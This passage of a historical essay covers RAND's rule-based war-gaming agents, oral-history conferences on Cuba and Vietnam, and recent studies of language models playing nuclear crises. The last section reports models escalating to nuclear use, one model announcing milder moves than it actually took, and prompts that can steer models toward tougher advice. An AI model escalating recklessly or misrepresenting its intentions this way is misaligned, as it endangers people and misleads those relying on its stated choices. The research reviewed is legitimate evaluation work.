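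The exercise was a sensible response to a real weakness, since hardly anyone outside the agencies could challenge a secret estimate. It forced CIA analysts to defend assumptions about Soviet aims that they had seldom stated. But Bush's CIA appointed no panel of experts who thought the threat was exaggerated, and the members of the panel it did appoint came to the conclusions the organizers had picked them for. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that the panel had represented only one segment of informed opinion. Nobody was assigned to weigh its case against the CIA's. According to Anne Cahn's *Killing Detente* (1998), Nitze and the other senior critics easily outargued the agency's much younger analysts, but that did not show that their estimate was more accurate.

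Newspapers reported the panel's conclusions at the end of 1976. Pipes and Nitze helped lead a new lobby for higher military spending, and Ronald Reagan gave them both posts when he became president.

### Programs in place of players

Marshall also wanted better ways to study how a war might develop. In 1979 the Pentagon invited proposals, and the next year RAND began work on the Strategy Assessment Center, paid for by Marshall's office and the Defense Nuclear Agency. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, complained that American analysts concentrated on stereotyped missile duels, relied on one or two standard scenarios and ignored the Soviet view. War games were much richer, but they were slow, and nobody could rerun one with slightly different conditions or a single judgment changed. Officials who disliked the results of the SIGMA games in the 1960s could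 blame the players or the umpires.

RAND's solution was to replace the players with computer programs. A Red Agent made Soviet decisions and a Blue Agent made American ones. Simpler programs represented other countries and calculated the results of combat. Analysts could still take over a side or overrule a program. Levin and Builder (1982) explained in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* that the reasons for a program's actions would be explicit and reproducible, so people could debate them. Analysts could find and change the rule behind every decision, which is not possible with the language models that researchers put in the same role forty years later.

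In the early version, the Red Agent compared the state of the world with a library of situations that analysts had worked out in advance, found the closest match and followed its instructions. These could include running a smaller game inside the main one to project what would happen next. Suppose the Red Agent was evaluating an invasion of Iran, and in its built-in model the United States would protest but not fight. The smaller game would end in an easy victory, so the Red Agent would invade. If the actual Blue Agent then sent troops, the Soviet side would have made the kind of mistake real governments make. The designers wanted such mistakes because they thought a nuclear war was more likely to begin with a miscalculation than with confidence in victory.

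Experts disagreed about how the Soviet Union would behave, so RAND built several versions of the Soviet Union, called Ivans, and several of the United States, called Sams. An analyst defined an Ivan by choosing a setting for each of nine traits.

| Trait | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Expansionist ambitions | Adventuristic, opportunistic, conservative |
| Willingness to take risks | Low, moderate, high |
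| Assessment of the adversary's will | Conservative, neutral, contemptuous |
| Assessment of the adversary's intentions | Optimistic, neutral, alarmist |
| Insistence on keeping control of its empire | Moderate, adamant |
| Patience and faith in history | Low, moderate, high |
| Flexibility of objectives once committed | Low, moderate, high |
| Willingness to accept major losses | Low, moderate, high |
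| Looking ahead | One simple move, narrow and optimistic, broad and conservative |

Ivan 1 was adventurous and contemptuous of the United States, while Ivan 2 was more cautious. If the United States put its forces on worldwide alert, Ivan 1 might see this as a timid, minimal response and carry on, while Ivan 2 might be alarmed and change his plans. Team B had in effect given the government a single Ivan, but with two, an analyst could test whether an American plan worked against both.

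The table allows 13,122 different Ivans, and RAND expected to use between two and four. Davis and Winnefeld argued that the traits go together, since adventurous leaders also tend to take risks and underrate their opponents. They suspected a few well-chosen Ivans would be enough but admitted they could not yet prove it.

Even with so few Ivans, the number of cases grew quickly. In 1982 the team ran five versions of a conflict that began with a Soviet move into Iran. The outcomes ranged from a partition of Iran without a superpower war to an intercontinental nuclear war. In one version, the Soviet program called off its plan because American troops arrived so fast. But a proper study would have needed at least 5,760 runs, and preferably about 410 million, to cover the likely variations in behavior, forces and battle results. The team expected to complete two to four runs a day, so even the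 smaller number would have taken roughly six to twelve years of working days. Shortcuts and random sampling might have cut this to between a few months and about a year. Hitch had faced the same growth in cases in 1955, and faster computers had since made more runs possible, but still not enough.

The designers also considered bar charts of how often the runs ended in peace, limited war or nuclear war, but warned that such charts could be dangerous if misused. A chart based mostly on runs with Ivan 1 would show more wars than one based mostly on runs with Ivan 2. Similarly, the mix of prisoners and defectors had affected Gouré's findings on morale, and the choice of members had influenced Team B's conclusions.

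By 1986 the programs for national leaders had become more elaborate. In *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986), an analyst first wrote a short essay on an Ivan's view of the world, then filled in a checklist, ranked the escalations that Ivan might consider, and sketched his strategy as a decision tree. The analyst then turned this material into many if-then rules. One rule might have an Ivan treat a NATO mobilization as a warning of conventional war in Europe. The program used such rules to evaluate its current position, prospects and risks, and it could print a rough explanation of its choice.

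The developers of the war-gaming programs were unusually frank about their limits. Other "expert systems" of the time copied the rules of people such as doctors, who could learn from many cases. Davis and colleagues pointed out that war between superpowers had no real experts because it had never happened. They could not validate the programs in the ordinary sense, so they asked whether the programs did as well as human teams in war games, considered what experienced officials thought important, and helped analysts think more clearly. They expected people to overrule some of the programs' decisions and to find a few of them funny.

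They also left out the short-term and personal political pressures that often dominate a leader's decisions in ordinary crises. This simplified the programs but removed much of what had mattered in Vietnam. For example, a Blue Agent built this way had no rule for a president who feared that losing a small country would wreck his domestic program.

Davis and Winnefeld listed improper uses of their methods, including proving that one strategy was better than another, predicting events, and "snowing" senior officials, as they thought systems analysis had done in the early 1960s. The warning was sensible, but it depended on users to follow it. A few years later, in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, Davis (1989) described how the rigor of writing rules could change people's basic ideas about escalation, and he still thought the approach had "enormous, even revolutionary" potential.

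The approach exposed assumptions that the older studies had buried, such as the belief that a nuclear war would end almost at once. Someone who thought an Ivan too reckless could find the rule responsible, change it and run the game again. But a clearly written rule could still be wrong, as could the programs that calculated combat. Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, also found it hard to learn how people and machines should work together. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies combat models, Davis and another RAND analyst, Donald Blumenthal, called the weak foundations of military models in general "the base of sand problem". The Pentagon's models then did rather poorly at predicting the quick defeat of Iraq in 1991.

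By then the system had reached several Pentagon offices and war colleges. RAND kept the combat programs in a successor it built for regional wars, but the Ivans and Sams largely fell out of use when the Cold War ended.

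## Former enemies compare their records, 1987 to 2001

RAND's Ivans were American guesses about how Soviet leaders thought. As the Cold War ended, two American scholars, James Blight and Janet Lang, found a way to ask the former enemies themselves. Their method, critical oral history, brings together decision-makers from each side of a crisis for several days with historians and many documents, a lot of them newly declassified. Nobody is supposed to read from a script. According to UNH Magazine's *Wage Peace, Not War*, the historians and documents help people remember and check faulty or self-serving memories. For example, a former official who says he always opposed a raid may have to explain a memo in which he asked for it.

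The first conference, in 1987, brought together Kennedy's advisers from the Cuban missile crisis, and they realized they needed to hear from the other side. Over the next 15 years Blight and Lang organized five more meetings on the crisis, in Moscow, Antigua and Havana. Robert McNamara let them use him as "bait", in Lang's word. Without him, Fidel Castro would probably have stayed away.

### Nuclear warheads in Cuba

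In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building missile bases in Cuba. Kennedy blockaded the island, and Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. For years the usual story was that Kennedy's cool management had made an aggressor back down. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents, credits the conferences with helping to overturn that story. Historians now tend to think that both leaders brought on the crisis by acting recklessly and then backed away. Kennedy's government had been sabotaging Cuba and plotting to kill Castro. According to the Los Angeles Times, McNamara said at the 1989 Moscow conference that if he had been a Cuban or a Soviet he would have seen "considerable evidence" of an American plan to invade. He insisted that neither he nor Kennedy had ever intended to.

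The biggest surprise came in Havana in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, revealed that it had included tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invading army. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 of them: 80 warheads for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for battlefield rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. Another 64 warheads for longer-range missiles and submarine torpedoes brought the total to 162, although 24 never left their ship.

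American intelligence had not found any warheads. Planners assumed that the longer-range missiles had nuclear warheads, but they discounted tactical ones even after seeing photographs of the battlefield rockets. They also mistook the cruise missiles, which could have destroyed the American base at Guantánamo, for ordinary coastal defenses. Several of Kennedy's advisers had recommended an air strike or an invasion without knowing about the tactical warheads.

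It is less certain that Soviet commanders would have fired. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* treats it as settled that they needed no permission from Moscow. They were able to fire, but the Soviet defense minister never signed the draft order allowing it. Gribkov said he had given the permission orally. On October 27 Moscow sent a cable forbidding any use without its order. The National Security Archive takes the cable as a sign that Soviet leaders feared their commanders would fire, and thinks the commanders would very likely have done so against a landing. The danger was serious, but the cable also gave the commanders a clear reason to hold back.

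McNamara was so shocked in Havana that he thought the translation must be wrong, according to History News Network. He asked whether Castro had known about the warheads, whether he would have recommended using them, and what would then have happened to Cuba. McNamara later recalled in the documentary *The Fog of War* that Castro said he had known, that he had in fact recommended using them, and that Cuba would have been totally destroyed.

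By Schelling's reasoning, the tactical warheads could not deter an invasion, because the Americans did not know about them. Castro's answer is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that a small country will always put its survival first. In November he pleaded to keep the weapons, but the Soviet envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, refused. The warheads left on December 1, on a ship whose cargo American intelligence never identified.

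### McNamara in Hanoi

In 1995 McNamara published *In Retrospect*, where he wrote of the Vietnam War that "we were wrong, terribly wrong". That November he went to Hanoi to propose a similar series of meetings. He wanted to test whether both governments had missed chances to get what they wanted without the war, which had killed 58,000 Americans and, by the organizers' figure, more than three million Vietnamese.

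General Vo Nguyen Giap, who had commanded the North's army, rejected the idea at once. Karnow (1999), in *Never Again*, quotes his reply: "You were the enemy; you wished to defeat us." Giap told McNamara that the war had been a noble sacrifice, and that his side had missed no opportunities and would do nothing differently.

The two groups still met seven times by July 1998, six times in Hanoi and once in Italy. The main conference took place from June 20 to 23, 1997. Shipler (1997) reported on it for the *New York Times* in *Robert McNamara and the Ghosts of Vietnam*. General Westmoreland refused to go because he thought it would look like paying homage to the enemy. Walt Rostow declined because he expected 90 percent of the information to come from the American side.

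Rostow's forecast was nearly right. The Vietnamese hosts had promised documents from their archives but provided none, and their delegates had written orders not to give interviews. Nguyen Co Thach, the former foreign minister who led the delegation, said there had been discussions in Hanoi about negotiating with Washington, "but we are not permitted to publicize them."

### What each side admitted

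McNamara admitted that he had been wrong to see Ho Chi Minh as a pawn of Moscow and Beijing, and said Washington had regarded Ho as a communist first and a nationalist second. Tran Quang Co, a former Vietnamese deputy foreign minister, said the Americans had also mistaken a temporary dividing line for a border between two countries, and had wrongly believed that North Vietnam wanted to overthrow its neighbors.

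McNamara denied that the United States had ever set out to destroy the government in Hanoi. His hosts found this hard to accept, because the Americans had paid for much of France's war against them. The American fear of communism also puzzled them, and they asked why the United States had not fought to stop it in China in 1949 or in Cuba in 1959. The Americans answered by listing crises from the early 1960s.

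The Vietnamese admitted much less. Chester Cooper, who had worked on Johnson's secret diplomacy, asked whether any of their own beliefs about the United States had been wrong, and a long silence followed. In private they said the Foreign Ministry had relied on news summaries and copies of *Time* and *Newsweek*. When Nicholas Katzenbach, a former undersecretary of state, asked how they might have corrected the American belief in the domino theory, they laughed and did not answer.

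The mistakes they did mention were mostly cases of trusting foreign powers too much. Co said that before 1945 they had expected American support for independence. Luu Doan Huynh, a historian and retired diplomat, called the 1954 Geneva agreement a disaster because the Soviet Union and China had pushed the Vietnamese communists into accepting a divided country and the promised elections never took place. Neither man was admitting that Hanoi shared any blame for the war. Conceding more would have implied that Vietnam could have been unified with fewer deaths, which was dangerous for an official to say in Hanoi even in 1997.

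### Pleiku

The attack at Pleiku on February 7, 1965, killed eight Americans and wounded more than 100. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, was in Saigon that day, and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, was in Hanoi. American officials concluded that North Vietnam's leaders had timed the attack to send a message. George Ball, who privately doubted the case for bombing, told reporters that Hanoi was deliberately testing the will of the American and South Vietnamese governments. American planes struck the North within hours, and a sustained bombing campaign began in March.

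In 1997 Cooper asked the Vietnamese why Hanoi had attacked Pleiku. Lieutenant General Dang Vu Hiep, who had been stationed nearby, replied that a local commander had made the decision. The commander's 30 commandos had prepared for a long time under general orders to treat Americans and South Vietnamese soldiers alike. Hiep said that nobody in Hanoi had given instructions for this attack and that the attackers had not known Bundy was in Saigon. They received medals for it, and Kosygin was displeased.

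The timing of the attack was weaker evidence than it seemed in Washington. In the previous 14 weeks the Viet Cong had made two other major attacks on Americans, at the Bien Hoa air base and at an officers' hotel in Saigon. At that rate, the chance of a major attack in any given week was about one in seven. The visits of Bundy and Kosygin together covered about a week, so the attack could well have coincided with them by chance.

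Hiep's account also has problems, since no document supports it and versions of it differ. In Karnow's version, the guerrillas did not know that there were Americans at the base, which is hard to believe because the helicopter field was full of them. The attack also opened the Viet Cong's spring offensive in the area, so senior commanders had at least ordered their units to step up the fighting. It is reasonable to believe that Hanoi did not pick the day, but the attack carried out a policy that Hanoi had chosen.

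Cooper and McNamara conceded that Washington would have seen the attack differently if it had known this. Karnow doubts that this knowledge would have stopped the bombing, and he is probably right. Officials had been planning gradual pressure since the previous autumn, and Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of February 11* quotes Bundy's report to Johnson that "without U.S. action defeat appears inevitable". Bundy later compared incidents like Pleiku to streetcars, meaning that another would soon have come along. The misreading affected the timing and justification of the bombing much more than the decision to bomb.

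### A meeting in Warsaw that never happened

The conference also covered the secret peace contacts of 1965 to 1968, all of which failed. Brown University's *Former U.S., Vietnamese leaders to reexamine war, chances for peace* (1997) lists them by code name, including "Marigold", a Polish attempt that began in June 1966.

A Polish diplomat carried messages between Hanoi and Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge in Saigon. By early December the American ambassador in Warsaw was ready to meet his North Vietnamese counterpart. Then American planes bombed targets around Hanoi on December 2 and 4, and again on December 13 and 14. The Poles reported that the contact was over.

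American officials considered the raids a separate matter. Johnson had approved them weeks earlier, and few of the officers who scheduled them knew about the talks. Some officials also suspected that the Poles had exaggerated Hanoi's interest. The North Vietnamese concluded from the bombing of their capital, in the week of a first meeting, that the offer was either a trick or an attempt to force them into talks.

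The historian James Hershberg, who took part in the conference and later wrote a book on Marigold, found that Hanoi was really interested and had sent an official to Warsaw with instructions. By his account, each ambassador waited on December 6 for the other side to initiate a meeting. Formal talks did not begin until May 1968, and more than 11,000 Americans died in 1967.

At the 1997 conference the Vietnamese still described the American offers as propaganda meant to make Johnson look like a peacemaker. McNamara pounded the table and insisted that this was not the main purpose of most of the offers. Luu Van Loi, a retired diplomat, said his government could not take any of the proposals with total seriousness "because of the bombing". Two of McNamara's colleagues partly agreed with the Vietnamese. Katzenbach said somebody had always been around to sabotage the negotiations, and Cooper had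 come to regard them as a charade by the end of 1967.

### Whether there was a settlement to miss

In 1999 McNamara, Blight and colleagues published *Argument Without End*, which includes long extracts from the meetings. McNamara concluded that both sides had missed opportunities throughout the war. The strongest support came from the Vietnamese account of 1962, in which Hanoi considered a coalition for South Vietnam similar to the neutral government the great powers had agreed on for Laos. The coalition might have included Diem and lasted 10 or 20 years. The historian Fredrik Logevall also argues, in *Choosing War*, that Johnson could have negotiated a way out in 1964 or early 1965 and chose not to try.

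But Washington saw the opportunity for a neutral coalition and rejected it, so this was not a misunderstanding. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said at the time that this kind of neutralism was "tantamount to surrender". A neutral coalition would probably have ended in communist rule, as Washington feared, and Washington would not accept that until it had fought for years.

Later research on Hanoi's leaders makes a settlement after 1963 look even less likely. In *Hanoi's War* (2012), the historian Lien-Hang Nguyen argues that Le Duan, the Communist Party's first secretary, was the dominant figure, having pushed aside both Ho and Giap, and that he had opponents of his strategy arrested and wanted total victory in the South. Pierre Asselin, in *Hanoi's Road to the Vietnam War* (2013), finds that Hanoi was cautious until a party meeting in December 1963, when the militants won control and committed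 the North to a larger war. HistoryNet describes a letter from November 1965 in which Le Duan told his commander in the South that the Americans were unlikely to attack the North hastily, because the North's allies might respond. He presumably meant an invasion, since the bombing had been going on for months, and the Americans never did invade.

If Nguyen and Asselin are right, a meeting in Warsaw would have started talks without ending the war. The talks that began in 1968 took more than four and a half years to produce an agreement. The North's southern allies were another obstacle. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* points to research by Robert Brigham, a coauthor of McNamara's book, showing that Hanoi sometimes sent signals about negotiating that the southern movement opposed, and that the southerners sent conflicting signals of their own.

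This research also reveals a weakness in the conferences. Critical oral history needs the people who made the decisions, and Le Duan had died in 1986. Thach and Co, who did much of the talking in Hanoi, joined the party's Central Committee only after the war. The leading Vietnamese speakers were diplomats, who knew a lot about failed messages and probably less about why the party's leaders chose to fight. Giap had been one of those leaders, but by Nguyen's account he lost many of the arguments, and he could not easily say so to McNamara.

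### McNamara as a witness

McNamara's memory was also unreliable. In Hanoi he seemed surprised to hear that there had been no second attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964. The *New York Review* critic found this odd, because the evidence for that attack had been doubtful at the time. McNamara also maintained that the secret raids on the North's coast before the incident had little hostile intent, but in 1964 he had told Johnson that they had undoubtedly played a part in it.

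McNamara blamed much of the failure on ignorance, and wrote in his memoir that Washington had lacked experts on Vietnam. Harold Ford, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a study of three episodes between 1962 and 1968, shows that the agency's analysts understood the situation well and repeatedly doubted that more military pressure could win. McNamara received at least some of this advice. According to Karnow, by February 1966 he was privately telling reporters that no amount of bombing could end the war.

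According to a review in The Nation, his later view was that each side had misread the other 100 percent of the time, which is an overstatement. Le Duan judged correctly that the Americans would not invade, and the Americans were right that Hanoi ultimately controlled the war in the South, which many of the war's opponents denied. Each government understood the other's main aim fairly well and was prepared to fight to defeat it.

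McNamara's remedy was for leaders to deal with their enemies directly and patiently. He cited the example of the American envoy Richard Holbrooke, who spent fifty hours in 1998 discussing the crisis in Kosovo with the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic, though NATO began bombing Serbia the following March.

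## AI models as strategists in war games and in the Iran war, 2024 to 2026

RAND's Ivans and Sams of the 1980s followed rules that an analyst could read, dispute and change. From 2024 researchers gave the same roles to language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to respond in text. A language model's response to an opponent crossing a border depends on its training, its instructions and partly on chance, rather than on a rule someone wrote for that situation. Researchers can therefore learn how a model plays only by running the game many times.

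### The first experiments

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early study in 2024. In each game, a single model played eight invented countries, which spent 14 simulated days choosing among 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with games starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Elbaum and Panter, who later reused the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), report that all five of Rivera's models escalated, often suddenly, and that none became more peaceful over the course of a game. A few games ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated the most and was the only model trained without human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust it to give more of the kind people prefer.

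Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. Jacquelyn Schneider, who helped write both studies, also co-wrote the history of the SIGMA games. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced.

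### A crisis between two models

Payne (2026) thought earlier experiments were too simple to show how players build reputations and learn about each other. For *AI Arms and Influence*, he designed a longer game at King's College London in which two models lead rival nuclear powers. State Alpha has 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Payne based the states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and their leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev.

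Each turn, a model writes an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its opponent's next move. It then announces its intended move and chooses its actual move, which may be different. Both sides choose at the same time. Once a side starts making nuclear threats, each of its moves carries a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that makes the move one to three steps more severe. The opponent cannot tell that it was an accident.

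The models chose from 30 options, which Payne adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder. He gave each option a severity score that the models did not see.

| Part of the ladder | Options | Scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender, symbolic gestures |
| Return to starting positions | 1 | 0 | |
| Pressure and conventional war | 11 | 3 to 100 | Formal protests, all-out conventional war |
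| Nuclear threats and first use | 5 | 125 to 450 | Putting nuclear weapons "under consideration" (125), one tactical strike (450) |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes (725), threat to destroy cities (850) |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack on the capital and population centers |

Under the game's rules, territory shifts after each turn toward the side that chose the more severe option, and a bigger difference in severity produces a bigger shift. A side that gets five points ahead wins outright. A threat to destroy cities has its full effect on territory only after one side has used a nuclear weapon.

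OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model also played itself once. Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

The table shows each model's record against the other two and the share of its 14 games in which it reached certain scores. A model's game against itself counts twice.

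| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or more | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850 or more | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly chose restraint and repeatedly underestimated how far its opponents would go. With a deadline, its highest score in a typical game rose from 175 to 900. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11, but GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won outright. In another, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote in its reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won after ordering a tactical nuclear strike.

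Under these rules, that is a sensible way to play. Ellsberg's desperate leader, who considers only victory and defeat, would be right to do so in Payne's game with a deadline, where the winner takes everything and no one has to live in the country afterward. Knowing when the game ends also matters, as it did in Dresher's air war.

Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other features of the scenarios. Some of the deadline scenarios also put strong pressure on the models in other ways. In one, the models were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation.

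The models also used reputation in ways that Schelling would have recognized. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but in most of its more severe moves it went further than it had announced. Its opponents had a record of this behavior but did not adjust to it. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and opponents chose a milder option on the next turn only 27 percent of the time. To tell how much the threats achieved, one would also need to know how often opponents chose a milder option without being threatened.

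No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may let models learn to escalate but not to surrender. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a concession gives up territory, and territory decides the winner.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, or 20 of the 21, a figure many headlines repeated. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself over an alliance, in which neither side went beyond a score of 125 in 40 turns. Accounts of the study sometimes confuse its figures. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives 95 percent as the share of games in which at least one side made nuclear signals. In Payne's paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both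 sides did in 95 percent.

The figure for nuclear use is probably somewhat too high, because Payne counts every move that scores 450 or more, including the threats at 850 and 950, which involve no explosion. He mentions three occasions when a side threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

A rate per game also gives a misleading idea of how readily the models chose nuclear weapons. The games contained about 650 choices. By one of Payne's counts, 28 of them scored 450 or more and had another turn after them. Even if all 42 choices on the final turns were nuclear as well, the total would be 70, or about 11 percent. Small risks add up over a long game. If each choice carried an independent 5 percent chance of nuclear use, a 15-turn game with 30 choices would include it with probability

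1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.79

Both ways of counting matter, but the rate per game matters more because a government would care most about whether a crisis ends in nuclear war. However, that rate depends heavily on how many turns the game's designer allows.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose less severe moves that accidents then escalated to all-out war. Payne concludes that the models treat total annihilation as the line not to cross, whereas human leaders have refused to use any nuclear weapon since 1945. The scoring may explain some of the difference, because a tactical strike in the game destroys forces and gains territory, and killing civilians carries no penalty.

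### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of long games. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, a technology company. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by placing different real countries in the scenarios and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, for a total of 380,560 responses.

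In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its responses and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, although the version just before it had reached a score of 450 or more in 86 percent of Payne's games. GPT-5.2, which was in both studies, was also much less warlike when it answered single questions than in Payne's games.

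The models also gave inconsistent answers. All five responses to an escalation prompt matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' advice depended on the country they were advising. On average they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. An earlier 400-scenario study led by Jensen found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. But it measured escalation in general, so the results do not directly conflict.

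The benchmark includes no human answers for comparison. Experts disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so 43 percent agreement might be worse than what a group of generals would achieve, or about the same.

### Training text or the rules of the game

Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear policy, attribute the escalation to the models' training text. Writers on nuclear strategy have written much more about threats, commitment and resolve than about ending a nuclear war or keeping a conventional war from becoming one. A model trained on this literature will reproduce that emphasis. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should now write with AI models in mind as readers. If they are right, the defense intellectuals of the 1950s still influence strategic advice through models trained on their books.

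League and Dawson offered a different explanation in September 2026 in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the models set their own aims. The crisis produced nuclear demonstrations but no war. When they gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

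League and Dawson concluded that escalation might come from a game's objectives rather than a model's disposition, but they admit that a few runs of three versions cannot settle this. Their game differed from Payne's in two ways, and they do not know which difference mattered. It gave the models no goals at first, and it let them describe moves freely instead of choosing from a menu.

Other results give each side some support. GPT-4-Base, which was trained on text without human feedback, escalated most in Rivera's study, as the training-text explanation predicts. But text alone cannot explain why models probably trained on similar text behave so differently. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never came close. The objective cannot explain this difference either, because the scenario was the same.

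The benchmark fits the game-objective explanation better, since its scenarios have no winner and the models almost never chose nuclear use. It also suggests that the list of options matters less than one might think. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 19 percent of the escalation responses, mostly to combine or qualify the listed options. It seems most likely that the goal determines how much pressure there is to escalate, and that training determines how much pressure a particular model needs to escalate. A fair test would run the same game with and without a goal, on several models, hundreds of times. League and Dawson want such experiments and warn that repeating a game with a single model only measures that model's bias precisely.

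Some critics doubt that these are war games at all. Panda and Reddie argue that a war game studies human judgment, so a game between models shows only how models behave. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that games are useful because human players, like real leaders, hold personal grudges, forget things and think about survival. The SIGMA games, which McNamara thought too emotional, were right about the bombing of North Vietnam. Cohen's objection is a good reason not to use models as stand-ins for Iranian or Chinese leaders, but it has less force when the aim is to learn how a model would behave as an adviser.

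### Turning the escalation down

Elbaum and Panter, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, showed that users can reduce escalation without technical training. They ran Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model whose developers had done little to make it safe, and gave each country's moves an escalation score. The average score was 6.37 at the default temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the score by 48 percent. An instruction of fewer than 50 words, asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted, cut it by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent.

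They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. However, they tested only one small model, with ten runs of each version. The game also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a lower escalation score does not necessarily mean better strategy. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time, although his rules penalized restraint harshly.

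If fifty words can make a model's advice milder, fifty other words can probably make it tougher. An official who wants support for an attack could write them, which would be a quicker way to get the desired answer than choosing the members of Team B. In the benchmark, sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear options for three of the eight models by 4 to 8 percentage points.

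### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After a month they had struck 13,000 targets.

In the Iran war, American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the software company Palantir. Such systems combine intelligence from many sources, suggest targets and rank them for people to approve. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude during the war and helped produce targets at a pace inconceivable five years earlier.

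Maven proposes targets but not strategy. It can help an officer find a missile launcher and decide whether to hit it before or after a radar station, but it does not work out whether destroying either will make Iran's government give way, or whether the war is worth fighting. Summers describes a similar division in British targeting, where a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is a good idea. A lawful strike can still split an alliance or anger a country whose help will be needed to end the war. The war games therefore provide little evidence of how Maven performed, nor does its performance show much about whether a model could give good strategic advice.

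The worst known mistake came on the first day, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. News organizations have cited American officials confirming American involvement, and have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

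The three reported causes have different remedies. Better data would have fixed the first. In the second, people had a warning and did not act on it. The third is harder to establish, because software that uses an old file correctly will still recommend the wrong building. O'Connor compares Minab with the 1988 case in which an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew, and no AI was involved.

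Speed probably made mistakes harder to catch. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though reviewers had longer than that for each target, because many teams can work at once and planners had probably chosen a lot of the first day's targets before the war. Still, O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who says that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

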